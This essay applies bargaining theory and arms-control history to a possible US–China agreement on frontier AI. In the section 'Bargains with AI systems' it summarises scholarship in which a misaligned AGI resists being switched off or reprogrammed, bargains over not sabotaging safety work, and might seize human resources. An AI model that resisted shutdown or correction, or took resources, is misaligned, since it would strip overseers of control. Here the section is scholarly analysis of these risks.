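The commitment problem is more serious. Suppose A and B are dividing an income of 100 a year for ten years, and war costs each side 10% of whatever is at stake. A has a 70% chance of winning today, so fighting now is worth 600 to A and 200 to B. In a year, B will be stronger, and A's chance will fall to 30%. B could offer A 650 over the decade, and both would prefer that to war. But after the first year, B could expect 540 from fighting over the remaining 900, so it would not settle for less, and A could get no more than 360. Even if A took all of the first year's income, it would end up with at most 460, less than the 600 it expects from fighting now. A therefore fights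 now, because B cannot commit to honoring the deal once it is stronger.

A slower shift would have left room for peace. If A's chance fell only to 65%, B would be willing to leave A as much as 775 over the decade. Fast shifts are a worry with AI because capabilities can change a great deal in the time it takes to negotiate. A treaty can even cause the shift, since a rival that catches up while the leader pauses can then demand better terms. But if a treaty preserves the lead, the rival may refuse it. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that puts it permanently in second place, and that the United States must therefore be ready to threaten throttling to get one. Such a threat would make China's alternative to a deal worse, which would extend the range of acceptable deals to include terms more favorable to the United States.

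### Patience, membership and depth

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, shows that making parties care more about the future can make an agreement easier to enforce but harder to reach. In his model, two states first bargain over which of two deals to adopt and then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma to enforce it. The more the states care about the future, the more each one values the lasting benefits of the deal it prefers, and so each holds out for that deal.

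The delay can be long. If each side wants a 60–40 split in its own favour and loses 10% of the total each year without a deal, Fearon's formula gives an expected delay of two years when they discount the future at 10% a year. At 2% a year, the expected delay is ten years, unless one side gives in at the outset. The model is very simple and doesn't let the parties split the difference, which real negotiators often can. It is still plausible that caring more about the future would delay a deal on AI, because a government would think hard about any ceiling it expected to last for decades. Negotiators could lower the stakes with a short agreement that they expect to renew, though each side would then have less future benefit to lose by breaking it.

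Fearon also notes that states have no reason to bargain seriously over a deal they expect to be unenforceable, because they can agree to anything and ignore it later. If two rivals reach an agreement on AI quickly and easily, they may not expect its terms to bind them.

Adding members also makes a bargain harder to sustain. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett defined a treaty as self-enforcing if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. He found that such a treaty can have many members only when full cooperation would achieve little more than no cooperation.

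Suppose that each of ten countries loses 3.5 by restraining itself, but its restraint gives all ten, itself included, a benefit of 1 each. If all ten restrain themselves, each is better off by 6.5. But any one of them would do better still by leaving the agreement, because it would avoid the loss of 3.5 and give up only 1 in benefits. Members keep leaving until four remain. If one of those four left, the other three would lose more from restraint than they gained and would give up, so each has a reason to stay.

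An AI agreement might avoid this problem at first. Since a cap on frontier training needs both the United States and China, neither could leave and expect the other to keep complying. This mutual dependence would weaken if more countries became able to train frontier models, or if developers kept publishing models that anyone can download and modify. Axios reports that such models are closing the gap and spreading advanced capabilities beyond any one government's control.

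Even a treaty that everybody keeps may achieve little. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in a 1996 article, *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, that states mostly comply with treaties because those treaties ask for little more than the states would have done anyway. Treaties that demand more increase the temptation to cheat. If a stricter cap on AI training raised the reward for cooperating from 3 to 4 but the temptation to cheat from 5 to 10, the parties would need a discount factor of 0.67 instead of 0.5, or a harsher punishment.

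Compliance figures alone cannot prove or refute this argument, because a shallow treaty and a well-enforced deep one would both show high compliance. One has to estimate what the parties would have done without the treaty. By that test, the reported Shenzhen understanding on military AI is shallow. Shallow agreements can still be worth having. University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) argues for safety cooperation that would not require the United States to trust China, share frontier models with it or slow its own development. Such an agreement would be easy to keep, but it would not restrain the race.

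### What inspectors learn

Close inspection is the obvious remedy when rivals can cheat quickly, but it can also put the inspected state at risk. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that monitoring must reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that it endangers that state's security. Sometimes no arrangement can do both. They trace this conflict between transparency and security through Iraq's weapons programmes after the Gulf War, the arms races between the world wars, and the Cold War.

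In AI, an inspector who could confirm that a training run was below the cap might also learn how the developer trains its models, or which buildings to attack in a war. B might therefore refuse inspection even if it meant to comply. A would not know whether B was hiding a breach or protecting a secret, and might race as a precaution.

Vaynman and Tristan Volpe apply the argument to AI in Kreps and colleagues' collection. Nuclear facilities are distinctive and observable, but military and civilian AI are deeply intertwined and often do the same things. Inspectors checking one would have to look into the other, intruding on both military and commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe call this the "dead zone" of arms control. They propose that a cartel of leading states and companies make military AI recognisable through distinct hardware, verifiable watermarks or particular safety protocols. Companies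 would join to win government contracts and avoid exclusion from markets. This would reduce the need to search everything, but it would not stop a dangerous race in civilian AI, and a system that could give a state a decisive lead could well begin as a commercial product.

The conflict varies by technology and over time. Fearon (1998) gives satellites as an example of an invention that made new arms treaties feasible by improving monitoring. AI inspectors would need a comparable method that reveals the size of a training run and little else.

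### Is restraint rational for both powers?

Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI development is the rational choice for both the United States and China. The restraint must be mutual because holding back alone while a rival races is not rational in either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. If the danger is grave enough to make the race a stag hunt, each state's best response to the other's restraint is to hold back too, and Martin and Kelly are right. In a prisoner's dilemma, they are right only if the states expect to deal with each other for a long time, can detect cheating quickly and see little chance of a permanent win. *The Selfish Moratorium*, from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, argues more cautiously that a moratorium can serve a state's own interest under certain conditions,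 and treats whether those conditions hold today as a separate question.

People who see an AI race worth winning think bargains between rivals do not hold. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes two of them. In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner called a safety treaty fanciful because any government that took AI seriously enough to fear it would also see that falling months behind could mean falling behind for good. In 2026, Hunter Ash argued that nuclear deterrence is no guide because a state can own bombs without firing them. Ash said that if superintelligence is as dangerous as safety advocates believe, building it is the same as using it, and the loser has no chance to respond. Ash concluded that deterrence would fail unless the chance of catastrophe were well above 50%.

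The post's reply is that the threshold may be far lower than 50% and does not depend on how bad losing would be. That is correct, but the fear of losing still affects how sure a state must be that its rival will pause. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20%, winning is worth 10, and catastrophe is worth -100. If losing is worth -10, a state should pause when it thinks its rival is at least 40% likely to pause. If losing is worth -50, it needs to be about 67% sure. Ash is therefore wrong that the fear of losing rules out a deal, but the fear does raise the standard of proof that inspectors would have to meet.

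An article in Lawfare argues against the case for racing, saying that a truce makes more sense the closer the contest is. If so, the incentive to race is greatest for a country that is confident of winning, as the United States may be with its large lead in compute. But a country with a secure lead also risks the least by slowing down.

Sarah Kreps makes a case for speed that does not depend on winning the race. She argues that the greatest danger is a long period before AGI when states misjudge each other, so a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Miles Brundage replies in the same volume that the race is already leading companies to cut corners on safety. Brundage's objection seems stronger, because Kreps's argument requires rivals to be open, and rivals under pressure have more reason to hide what they are doing.

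Martin and Kelly's conclusion is therefore sound for two governments that both fear a catastrophe and can check on each other. The United States and China probably do not fit that description yet. In September, Trump said that whoever wins with AI wins, which implies the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. Opinion in the industry has moved further toward slowing AI development. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that he had discussed the need for a slowdown with White House officials, according to Axios.

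### Bargains with AI systems

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), Salib and Goldstein extend this reasoning from rival states to AI systems. They consider an AGI whose goals differ from those of its builders. Under present law the AGI belongs to a company, which will want to switch it off or reprogram it. The AGI has reason to resist, since either would stop it from achieving its goals, and its resistance gives humans more reason to act first. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma in which each side's best strategy is to disempower or destroy the other.

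Salib and Goldstein propose to give AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for wrongs, as corporations already can. The proposal does not depend on whether the systems are conscious. They envision many small exchanges, such as computing power in return for a cure for a cancer, rather than one grand contract in which humans and AIs promise not to attack each other. If either side broke that contract, nobody would be left to sue. Each small exchange would leave both parties better off, and the prospect of more would make peace worth more than a quick victory. An AI system with property would also have something to lose, so courts could deter it with fines.

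Salib and Goldstein think a right not to be switched off would do less on its own, because humans could not credibly promise to respect it as AI systems grew more capable, and because it would benefit the AI only by leaving humans worse off.

AI systems may be better than people at making promises. DiGiovanni (2026), in *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, suggests that developers could train commitments into a system and use tools that examine its inner workings to prove to others that the commitments are real. DiGiovanni expects bargaining over, among other things, pay for AI labour and for promises not to sabotage safety work. Credible commitments can also cause conflict. If one AI system commits to accepting no less than 50% of a resource and another commits to taking 70%, neither can back down.

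The main objection to Salib and Goldstein is that AI systems may stop needing anything humans can offer. Salib and Goldstein reply that people may remain better at some tasks, and that trade can continue even if they are better at none. If an AI system earns $1,000 an hour from research and would save only $20 an hour by doing its own maintenance, it gains by paying a human to do the maintenance. They use this principle, called comparative advantage, to argue that useful exchange could last much longer than many people expect.

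But comparative advantage shows only that both sides gain more from trading than from leaving each other alone. It does not guarantee that human wages will be enough to live on, or that an AI system will gain more from trading than from taking the land and energy that people use. The commitment problem arises here again, with humanity as the declining power. As AI systems grow stronger, they would be more tempted to take these resources, the value of human work to them might fall, and courts run by humans would find it harder to enforce contracts against them.

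## What did arms control treaties trade, and which of them lasted?

Rival states have negotiated weapons treaties for more than a century without a court to enforce them, so these treaties are the best evidence on whether agreements hold without one. A treaty can stay in force without restraining all its members. The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975, but the Soviet Union, which helped draft it, secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history for years afterwards.

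### Battleships by ratio

After the First World War the United States, Britain and Japan were building battleships that none of them could comfortably afford. In February 1922 they agreed with France and Italy to stop. The Washington Naval Treaty limited capital ships, which it defined as warships, other than aircraft carriers, that displaced more than 10,000 tons or carried guns larger than 8 inches. It set long-run limits of 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy, which gave the three largest navies a ratio of 5:5:3 (Foreign Relations of the United States, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1922). Each power had eighteen months to scrap its surplus ships and, with a few exceptions, could start no new ones for ten years.

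Japan made the most awkward concession, accepting 60% of the American limit. But it had begun the talks with only 55% of America's capital ships and 18% of its GDP, according to an encyclopedia article, *Washington Naval Treaty*, so an open race would probably have left it further behind. The head of its delegation, Katō Tomosaburō, saw that the deal would also shrink the American fleet and so reduce its threat to Japan's interests in the Pacific (National WWII Museum, *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*). Japan also won a concession on bases. The United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications or naval bases on most of their Pacific islands, including the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong, and Japan promised the same for Formosa and other islands. Without a strong base nearby, a large American fleet would have had difficulty fighting in Japanese waters.

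The treaty had no inspectors. The powers told each other when they laid a keel and gave the new ship's dimensions. Naval attachés could also see the construction for themselves, because battleships took years to build in shipyards that were hard to hide. These methods worked better for tracking the number of ships than their weight, and some Japanese and Italian cruisers secretly exceeded the treaty's 10,000-ton limit.

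Navies also competed in whatever the treaty did not limit. It capped the size of each cruiser but not the number, so they built more of them. It did not count aircraft carriers below 10,000 tons, and Japan designed one to stay under that limit. The 1930 London treaty closed some of these loopholes and extended the halt in battleship building to the end of 1936.

The ratio eventually caused the treaty system to collapse. A powerful "big navy" faction in Japan believed that war with the United States was inevitable and that Japan had to prepare for it as thoroughly as possible. Its officers saw a permanent 60% ratio as both an insult and a danger. As they gained influence, Katō's argument that the limits bound the stronger power more tightly lost support. Japan demanded equality, failed to get it, and gave the required two years' notice in December 1934. It then built battleships of nearly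 twice the permitted size. The treaty had restrained the most expensive weapons of its day for about fourteen years, a respectable result, but it depended on the weaker party continuing to think that an arms race would be worse.

### The Baruch Plan and the order of disarmament

In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. Its delegate to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, Bernard Baruch, proposed that it stop making them and dispose of its stock once a system of international control was working. Under this system, an international authority would own or control every dangerous stage of atomic work, starting with the uranium mines, and no state could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation.

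The Soviet Union replied by proposing the same steps in the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months, then work out controls.

Each order of steps put nearly all the risk on one side. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its mines and laboratories to foreigners and halted its own bomb project while the United States still had bombs. If the Americans had then found a reason to delay, Moscow would have had nothing left to bargain with. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have destroyed its arsenal before it could check whether anyone else was building one. Neither government could bind itself to carry out the later steps, which makes this a clear example of the commitment problem. Even if both sides had carried out every step, only the Americans would have known how to make a working bomb.

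Smaller steps might have helped, with a few bombs dismantled for each set of mines opened. They might also have changed nothing, because in August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. The Soviet Union tested its first one in 1949. Hatz reports that Zaidi and Dafoe blame the failure on growing Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics.

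### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) of 1968 left existing arsenals in place. It recognised as nuclear-weapon states the five countries that had tested a device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Every other member promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspection by the IAEA.

These members received two written assurances. Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge. Although the treaty calls this right inalienable, it is a negotiated one, because a state has it only if it keeps its promise not to build weapons. Article VI commits all members to negotiate in good faith towards an end to the arms race and nuclear disarmament, but it sets no deadline or numerical targets.

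A country that gives up the bomb is also much safer if its neighbours do so too, and inspectors give it some assurance that they have. The treaty does not list this benefit, which does not depend on what the five nuclear powers do. The benefit probably explains why so many states have stayed in the treaty even though its disarmament clause has disappointed them.

The IAEA's basic method is to check a state's declaration of its nuclear material against what inspectors find, using seals and cameras to detect whether anyone has moved anything between visits. In 2024 it carried out more than 3,000 checks in the field at over 1,300 sites, for 190 states. This method can miss undeclared work, as it did when Iraq ran a secret weapons programme alongside its declared facilities. After the programme came to light following the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA drew up an additional protocol that lets inspectors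 look for undeclared work, but each state chooses whether to accept it. Inspectors can also lose access during war. The agency stopped all its field work in Iran in February 2026, and by June had resumed only a routine inspection at the Bushehr power plant (IAEA (2026)).

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do. Of these, India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. *No Consensus, Again* (Bandarra, 2026) credits the NPT with a central role in preventing proliferation and finds that disarmament has been far harder to achieve. American promises to defend West Germany, Japan and South Korea also helped, because they gave three countries that could have built a bomb a reason not to.

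Disputes over the two halves of the bargain are almost certain because inspectors can find out whether a country has diverted plutonium, but nobody can measure whether a government is negotiating in good faith. The treaty's periodic review conferences have now failed three times in a row to agree on a final document, though the disputes that blocked them were narrower than the one over disarmament. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the United States blocked agreement in 2015 over a proposed conference on the Middle East, Russia did so in 2022 over its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear plant, and in 2026 the United States and Iran could not agree on what to say about Iran. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, describes support for the treaty as strong in rhetoric but weak in follow-through.

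### Missiles and the right to count them

Under their first missile agreements, signed in 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union counted each other's launchers by satellite and other intelligence because the Soviet Union would not admit inspectors. It agreed to admit them in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. Both countries gave up all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and by 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 of them. Each could inspect the other at short notice 20 times a year at first, a limit that fell in steps to 10, and could post monitors outside one of the other's missile factories. The inspections ended on schedule in 2001. The United States left the treaty in 2019, accusing Russia of deploying a banned cruise missile. Russia denied the accusation.

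A parallel series of treaties covered long-range weapons. START I, signed in 1991, limited each side to 6,000 warheads and 1,600 missiles and bombers. New START, which entered into force in 2011, lowered the limits to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It also capped launchers and bombers, deployed or not, at 800, so that neither side could keep a large reserve for a sudden build-up.

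Under New START, each side could make 18 inspections a year in the other's territory. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* describes the most demanding kind, of which there were ten a year. Inspectors arrived at a missile, submarine or bomber base at short notice, the hosts declared how many warheads sat on each missile, and the inspectors picked one missile to check. The hosts could cover the warheads as long as the inspectors could still count them. The inspectors therefore learned the number of warheads but almost nothing about their design. This was a practical answer to the problem, described by Coe and Vaynman, that inspection can endanger the state being inspected.

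Some weapons were counted by an agreed number instead of the actual one. Each heavy bomber counted as one warhead, although it could carry 16 to 20, because neither side normally kept nuclear weapons on its bombers and inspectors would have found none to count. Such a rule can work despite being inaccurate if it is equally inaccurate for both sides.

Each country used all 18 of its inspections in the first year, and the two exchanged 1,800 notifications about the movement and status of their weapons, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New START*. buzb.uz's *New START expires* puts the total over ten years at more than 300 inspections and 25,000 notifications. The inspection figure is plausible, since 18 a year by each country for the nine years before the Covid-19 pandemic would come to 324.

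The United States and Russia suspended New START inspections during the pandemic, and Russia then refused to let them resume. In February 2023 Russia announced that it was suspending the treaty, mainly because of American support for Ukraine, and stopped sending data. The United States then began to withhold its own. In its *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), the U.S. State Department was highly confident that Russia had made no large-scale breach of the limits in 2024, but thought that Russia may have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for part of the year. Satellites can reveal a new missile field, but they can't show how many warheads a particular missile carries.

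Russia thus seems to have kept roughly to the limits for nearly three years without inspections. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes that both countries had planned their new weapons assuming the limits would hold, so a quick build-up would have been costly. Habit and existing budgets can keep countries within a treaty's limits for a while after inspections stop.

New START allowed only one extension, which ran out on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to observe the main limits for another year, without verification. Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea, but apparently never answered the offer. On the day the treaty expired, he called instead for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" (Arms Control Association, *The End of New START and What's Next?*, 2026). For the first time since 1972, no treaty limits the two largest nuclear arsenals. If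 the United States and Russia loaded every missile and bomber to capacity, their deployed forces could nearly double, though the Federation of American Scientists thinks such a large increase is very unlikely.

Washington wants any successor to include China, which has refused because its arsenal is far smaller than those of the United States and Russia. When Trump, Xi and Putin discussed nuclear weapons in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, they agreed to a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) calls the outcome useful but woefully insufficient, and notes that the three countries have belonged to a formal nuclear dialogue since 2010 without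 any tangible result on arms control.

While the missile treaties were in force, the world's stock of nuclear warheads fell from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. The end of the Cold War caused much of the decline, and both governments made some cuts without a treaty, but the treaties let each side see that the other was cutting too.

### Chemical and biological weapons

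The conventions on chemical and biological weapons each ban a whole class of weapon and involve materials with ordinary civilian uses, but only the chemical weapons convention has inspectors.

The Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force in 1997 and has 193 members. They had to declare their chemical weapons and destroy them under the supervision of a new body in The Hague, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). In July 2023 the OPCW confirmed that the last of the declared stocks, which totalled more than 72,000 tonnes, had been destroyed. Its inspectors also visit private factories that make or use listed chemicals. In return, members may trade those chemicals with one another for peaceful purposes, while the convention restricts sales to non-members.

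Chemical companies helped make this work. Their trade associations advised the negotiators, and some firms let officials hold trial inspections at their plants. These trials showed how an inspector could confirm what a factory was making without learning how it made it. The companies had good reason to help, since none of them sold nerve gas and the trade restrictions would have hurt firms whose governments failed to join. Even so, inspections of American factories did not begin until 2000, because the United States was slow to pass the necessary law and regulations.

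Syria joined the convention in 2013, and OPCW investigators later found that it had used chemical weapons again after joining. Members may demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory at short notice, but none did in the convention's first 25 years.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, has no inspectors and no equivalent of the OPCW. A member that suspects another may complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused or its ally may have a veto. Governments accepted such a weak arrangement partly because they thought they were giving up little. The United States had abandoned its biological weapons in 1969, and few generals wanted a weapon that might infect their own troops.

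The Soviet Union seems to have treated the convention as an opportunity. It expanded its biological weapons programme inside what looked like a civilian biotechnology organisation. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme only in 1992.

Negotiators worked from 1995 to 2001 on a protocol that would have added declarations and visits to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put biodefence work and commercial secrets at risk. American drug companies had also opposed intrusive visits. Their worry was more serious than the chemical industry's, since a valuable strain of microbe fits in a vial and a visitor may learn a good deal by seeing how a company grows it. Verification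 was also technically harder than for chemical weapons, because equipment that makes vaccine can also make a weapon, and a programme can destroy its stock and regrow it later from a small sample.

### What the lasting treaties shared

Four features recur in the treaties that worked: only a few parties had to consent, the treaty limited objects that others could count, the parties were roughly equal, and whoever gave up the weapon got something in return.

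| | Essential parties | What others could count | Balance | Return for giving way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Washington Naval Treaty** | Three main navies | Battleships | Unequal by formula | Fewer rival bases near Japan |
| **Baruch Plan** (never adopted) | Two | Mines and plants | One side had the bomb | American disarmament, later |
| **NPT** | Two superpowers, and states able to build a bomb | Nuclear material | Unequal | Civil nuclear technology, unarmed neighbours |
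| **New START** | Two | Missiles, bombers and warheads | Near parity | The same limits on the other side |
| **Chemical Weapons Convention** | Two main possessors, and states with large chemical industries | Stockpiles and declared plants | Equal rules | Trade in chemicals |
| **Biological Weapons Convention** | A few states with programmes | Very little | Equal rules | Little beyond the ban |

Being able to count the weapons seems to matter most. The biological convention had equal rules and few essential parties, but still failed to restrain the member with the largest programme. Total membership matters less than one might expect. The NPT and the chemical convention are nearly universal, but the United States and the Soviet Union wrote most of the NPT, and the United States and Russia held over 90% of the declared chemical weapons.

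Parity is desirable but not necessary. The NPT has outlived every missile treaty, although it allows only some of its members to have nuclear weapons. States seem to tolerate inequality if they get something in return and do not feel endangered by it. What Japan got in return stopped looking adequate after about a decade. Parity does not guarantee that a treaty will last, either. The United States and Russia were close to equal when New START lapsed, but their quarrel over Ukraine had spread to the rest of their relationship. In 2024, China broke off nuclear talks with the United States over American arms sales to Taiwan. An AI agreement between the United States and China would be vulnerable to the same kind of dispute.

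Six cases are too few to determine which feature made some treaties last. States also choose which weapons to negotiate about, so the list may partly reflect which weapons they were willing to give up.

### How far the analogy reaches

The nuclear comparison dominates proposals for controlling catastrophic risks from AI. Hatz reviewed 43 works that use it and found that they mostly reject the phrase "arms race" for AI as a whole, because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a weapon. Critics in the review add that software is hard to detect, that private companies lead the field, and that AI develops too quickly for slow institutions. They also point out that no event has produced agreement about the danger of AI as Hiroshima did for nuclear weapons.

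The best reply to the point about detection is that inspectors can count the chips that frontier training needs, so they don't have to find software. Hatz reports that Baker, who studied nuclear treaty verification, thinks the difficulties with AI could be reduced to levels that nuclear inspectors have already managed, if governments focus on hardware and prepare the methods in advance. Large data centres are also difficult to conceal because of the size of their buildings and power supplies.

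That reply is right but incomplete, and it makes AI look less like the case of the biological convention and more like that of New START. But Sastry and colleagues, whom Hatz cites among the advocates of controlling chips, admit that chips give off no radiation and are harder to detect than uranium, and smugglers already bring a great many into China. Frontier data centres can also be built much faster than battleships, which took years. The fastest so far took about four months, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026).

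A deeper problem is that a fixed amount of compute would produce more capable AI over time. Even a cap below the compute that developers commonly use would not pause AI, as Finke observes, because data and algorithms keep improving. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a developer that kept to its cap could, after two years, train a model that would once have needed nine times as much compute. Missile limits also left engineers free to improve each missile, and both superpowers did so for decades. That mattered little, because a country that could already destroy its rival gained only so much from better missiles, but in AI the parties are competing over improvement itself. The Washington powers planned to review the effects of new technology after eight years, and an AI treaty would need to do so far more often. It would probably also push competition into algorithms,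 much as the naval treaty pushed it into cruisers.

Copying has no close nuclear parallel either. Somebody who steals a trained model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, can run as many copies as their chips allow, whereas a stolen warhead is only one warhead. If a developer publishes the weights, nobody can recall them. Sastry and colleagues concede that this could undermine controls on hardware. Running a model also takes far fewer chips than training it, so a regime that counts only the largest data centres would do little about a model whose weights are already out of its developer's control.

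The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better precedent for governing a privately owned industry than any nuclear treaty. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite it alongside the nuclear regime as a model for controlling compute. The convention shows that inspectors can work inside commercial plants, and that companies may support a treaty that protects their secrets and trade. The weak point in the comparison is that chemical firms gave up a product they did not sell, while a cap on frontier training would restrict AI companies' main product and give them much more reason to resist.

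Parity may be the hardest of the four features to reproduce. A treaty that froze the present American and Chinese shares of AI compute would be far more lopsided than the 5:3 ratio that Japan eventually rejected, and China already cites its smaller arsenal as the reason for staying out of nuclear talks. China would presumably want a higher share, or some equivalent of the Pacific bases clause, such as access to chips. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the NPT became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both saw an advantage in keeping other countries from getting nuclear weapons. They expect no comparable AI agreement until the major powers share some idea of what a stable balance in AI would be.

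Finke is more hopeful about states' motivation to accept oversight of AI. States accepted the IAEA's unprecedented intrusion because they believed nuclear war was an unacceptable risk, and leading AI experts in the United States and China have signed a statement comparing the risk from AI to that of nuclear war. But experts had also warned about atomic weapons before 1945, and governments began to consider giving up control of the weapons only after seeing their effects.

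Hatz defends the analogy on different grounds, arguing that it can be useful even where the technologies differ because it supplies concepts such as deterrence, helps people avoid schemes that have already failed, and makes drastic proposals respectable enough to discuss. Zaidi and Dafoe found that between 1944 and 1951 serious people did consider drastic plans for international control that would normally have seemed naive. None of those plans succeeded, and by the time the superpowers agreed on the NPT in 1968, five countries had the bomb.

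## What do trade, environmental and shared-resource treaties add?

An arms control treaty usually gives a state little besides the restraint of its rivals. Treaties on trade, the environment and shared resources need the cooperation of many more countries, some of which would gain by staying outside, so governments have had to find other inducements. World trade law lets an injured member withdraw trade benefits from the offender in proportion to the harm. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer put countries that stayed out at a disadvantage and paid poorer countries to join. The rules for the deep seabed and satellite orbits allocate resources that no state owns. Under an influenza scheme, the World Health Organization (WHO) makes contracts directly with drug companies.

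### Tariff concessions and licensed retaliation

Suppose Canada persuades the United States to lower its tariff on canoes from 10% to 4%, and cuts one of its own tariffs in return. Both belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO), which has 166 members. The United States writes the 4% into its schedule, a list of maximum tariffs annexed to the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), and may then charge less but not more. Because members must generally treat each other's goods alike, the 4% ceiling also applies to canoes from every other member.

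If Washington later wants to charge 8%, it must negotiate with Canada, which holds an "initial negotiating right", and with the largest foreign supplier of canoes if that is another country. An official note in the WTO's *Article XXVIII* says that including the largest supplier lets it protect its "contractual right". Since 1995 the member whose exports depend most on selling canoes to the United States has also been able to join the talks, which may help a small country. Washington would normally offer lower tariffs on other goods as compensation. If the talks fail, it may raise the tariff anyway, but the injured countries then have six months to withdraw concessions of roughly equal value. Members had begun or finished 58 renegotiations by February 2026, according to the WTO's *Factual Report on the Status of Renegotiations Under Article XXVIII* (2026).

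A government that breaks its promises without renegotiating them faces a formal dispute. In 2008 the United States began to require labels on beef and pork showing where the animal was born, raised and slaughtered. Slaughterhouses had to keep track of each animal's origin, and the cheapest way to do that was to buy only American animals. Canada and Mexico complained. The table compares the progress of their case with the normal time limits, taken from a chart by WKO, Austria's chamber of commerce.

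| Stage | Normal limit | Meat-label dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Consultations | 60 days | Canada asks for talks in December 2008 |
| Panel of trade experts | About nine months | Complainants request it in October 2009; it reports in 2011 |
| Appeal | 90 days | WTO adopts the ruling in July 2012 |
| Time to comply | By agreement or arbitration | New US rule in May 2013 |
| Panel on the new rule | 90 days | Complainants request it in August 2013; it reports in October 2014 |
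| Second appeal | 90 days | Ruling in May 2015 |
| Arbitration on retaliation | 60 days | US requests it in June 2015; decision on 7 December 2015 |

The United States lost at every stage, including over its 2013 rule, which made the labels stricter. Canada then asked to retaliate against $2.4 billion of American exports a year and Mexico against $713 million. *US–COOL Retaliation* (Bown and Brewster, 2017) reports that the arbitrators allowed Canada about $805 million and Mexico about $228 million. Congress repealed the labelling requirement eleven days later, before the WTO had formally authorised the retaliation. Neither country imposed the tariffs, though both kept the authority in reserve until they were sure that their cattle and hogs could cross the border freely (Congressional Research Service, *Country-of-Origin Labeling for Foods and the WTO Trade Dispute on Meat Labeling*, 2016).

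The arbitrators based the sums on lost export revenue, which they estimated by comparing actual sales with what they thought sales would have been without the labels. For example, if Canada would have sold a million hogs at $100 each but sold only 800,000 at $95, it lost $24 million. Bown and Brewster think the actual award was implausibly large. The labels were introduced around the time of the 2008 recession, which cut trade in almost everything, and before then the United States had never imported more than $2.5 billion of cattle and hogs a year from the two countries. In a much larger award in 2019, an arbitrator allowed the United States to retaliate against up to $7.5 billion of European trade a year over subsidies to Airbus (Scoop's *Arbitrator issues decision in Airbus subsidy dispute*).

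The threat of retaliation worked in the dispute over meat labels, but some governments accept retaliation rather than change their rules. From 1999 the European Community accepted American retaliation on $116.8 million of its exports a year because it would not lift its ban on beef from hormone-treated cattle.

The system also has a flaw in its voting rules. The WTO sets up panels, adopts rulings and authorizes retaliation unless every member objects, including the one that won. But appointing judges to its Appellate Body requires consensus, so one member can block an appointment. The United States began to do so, and in December 2019 the Appellate Body fell below the three judges it needs to hear a case. A government that loses before a panel can still appeal, and because the Appellate Body cannot hear the case, the WTO can neither adopt the ruling nor authorize retaliation. The United States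 filed such an appeal in 2020, after a panel ruled for China over tariffs from Trump's first term.

On 24 November 2026 the United States rejected a proposal by 132 members to fill the vacancies on the WTO's Appellate Body, the 102nd time the group had presented it. The WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) reports the American objection that the Appellate Body had created new rights and obligations. The United States says it has found 56 examples. Some members, including China but not the United States, have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves. Others want to make panel reports final. The reform talks have produced many ideas but so far little prospect of agreement (Trade β Blog, *Talks rich in ideas, but poor (so far) in prospects of agreement*, 2026).

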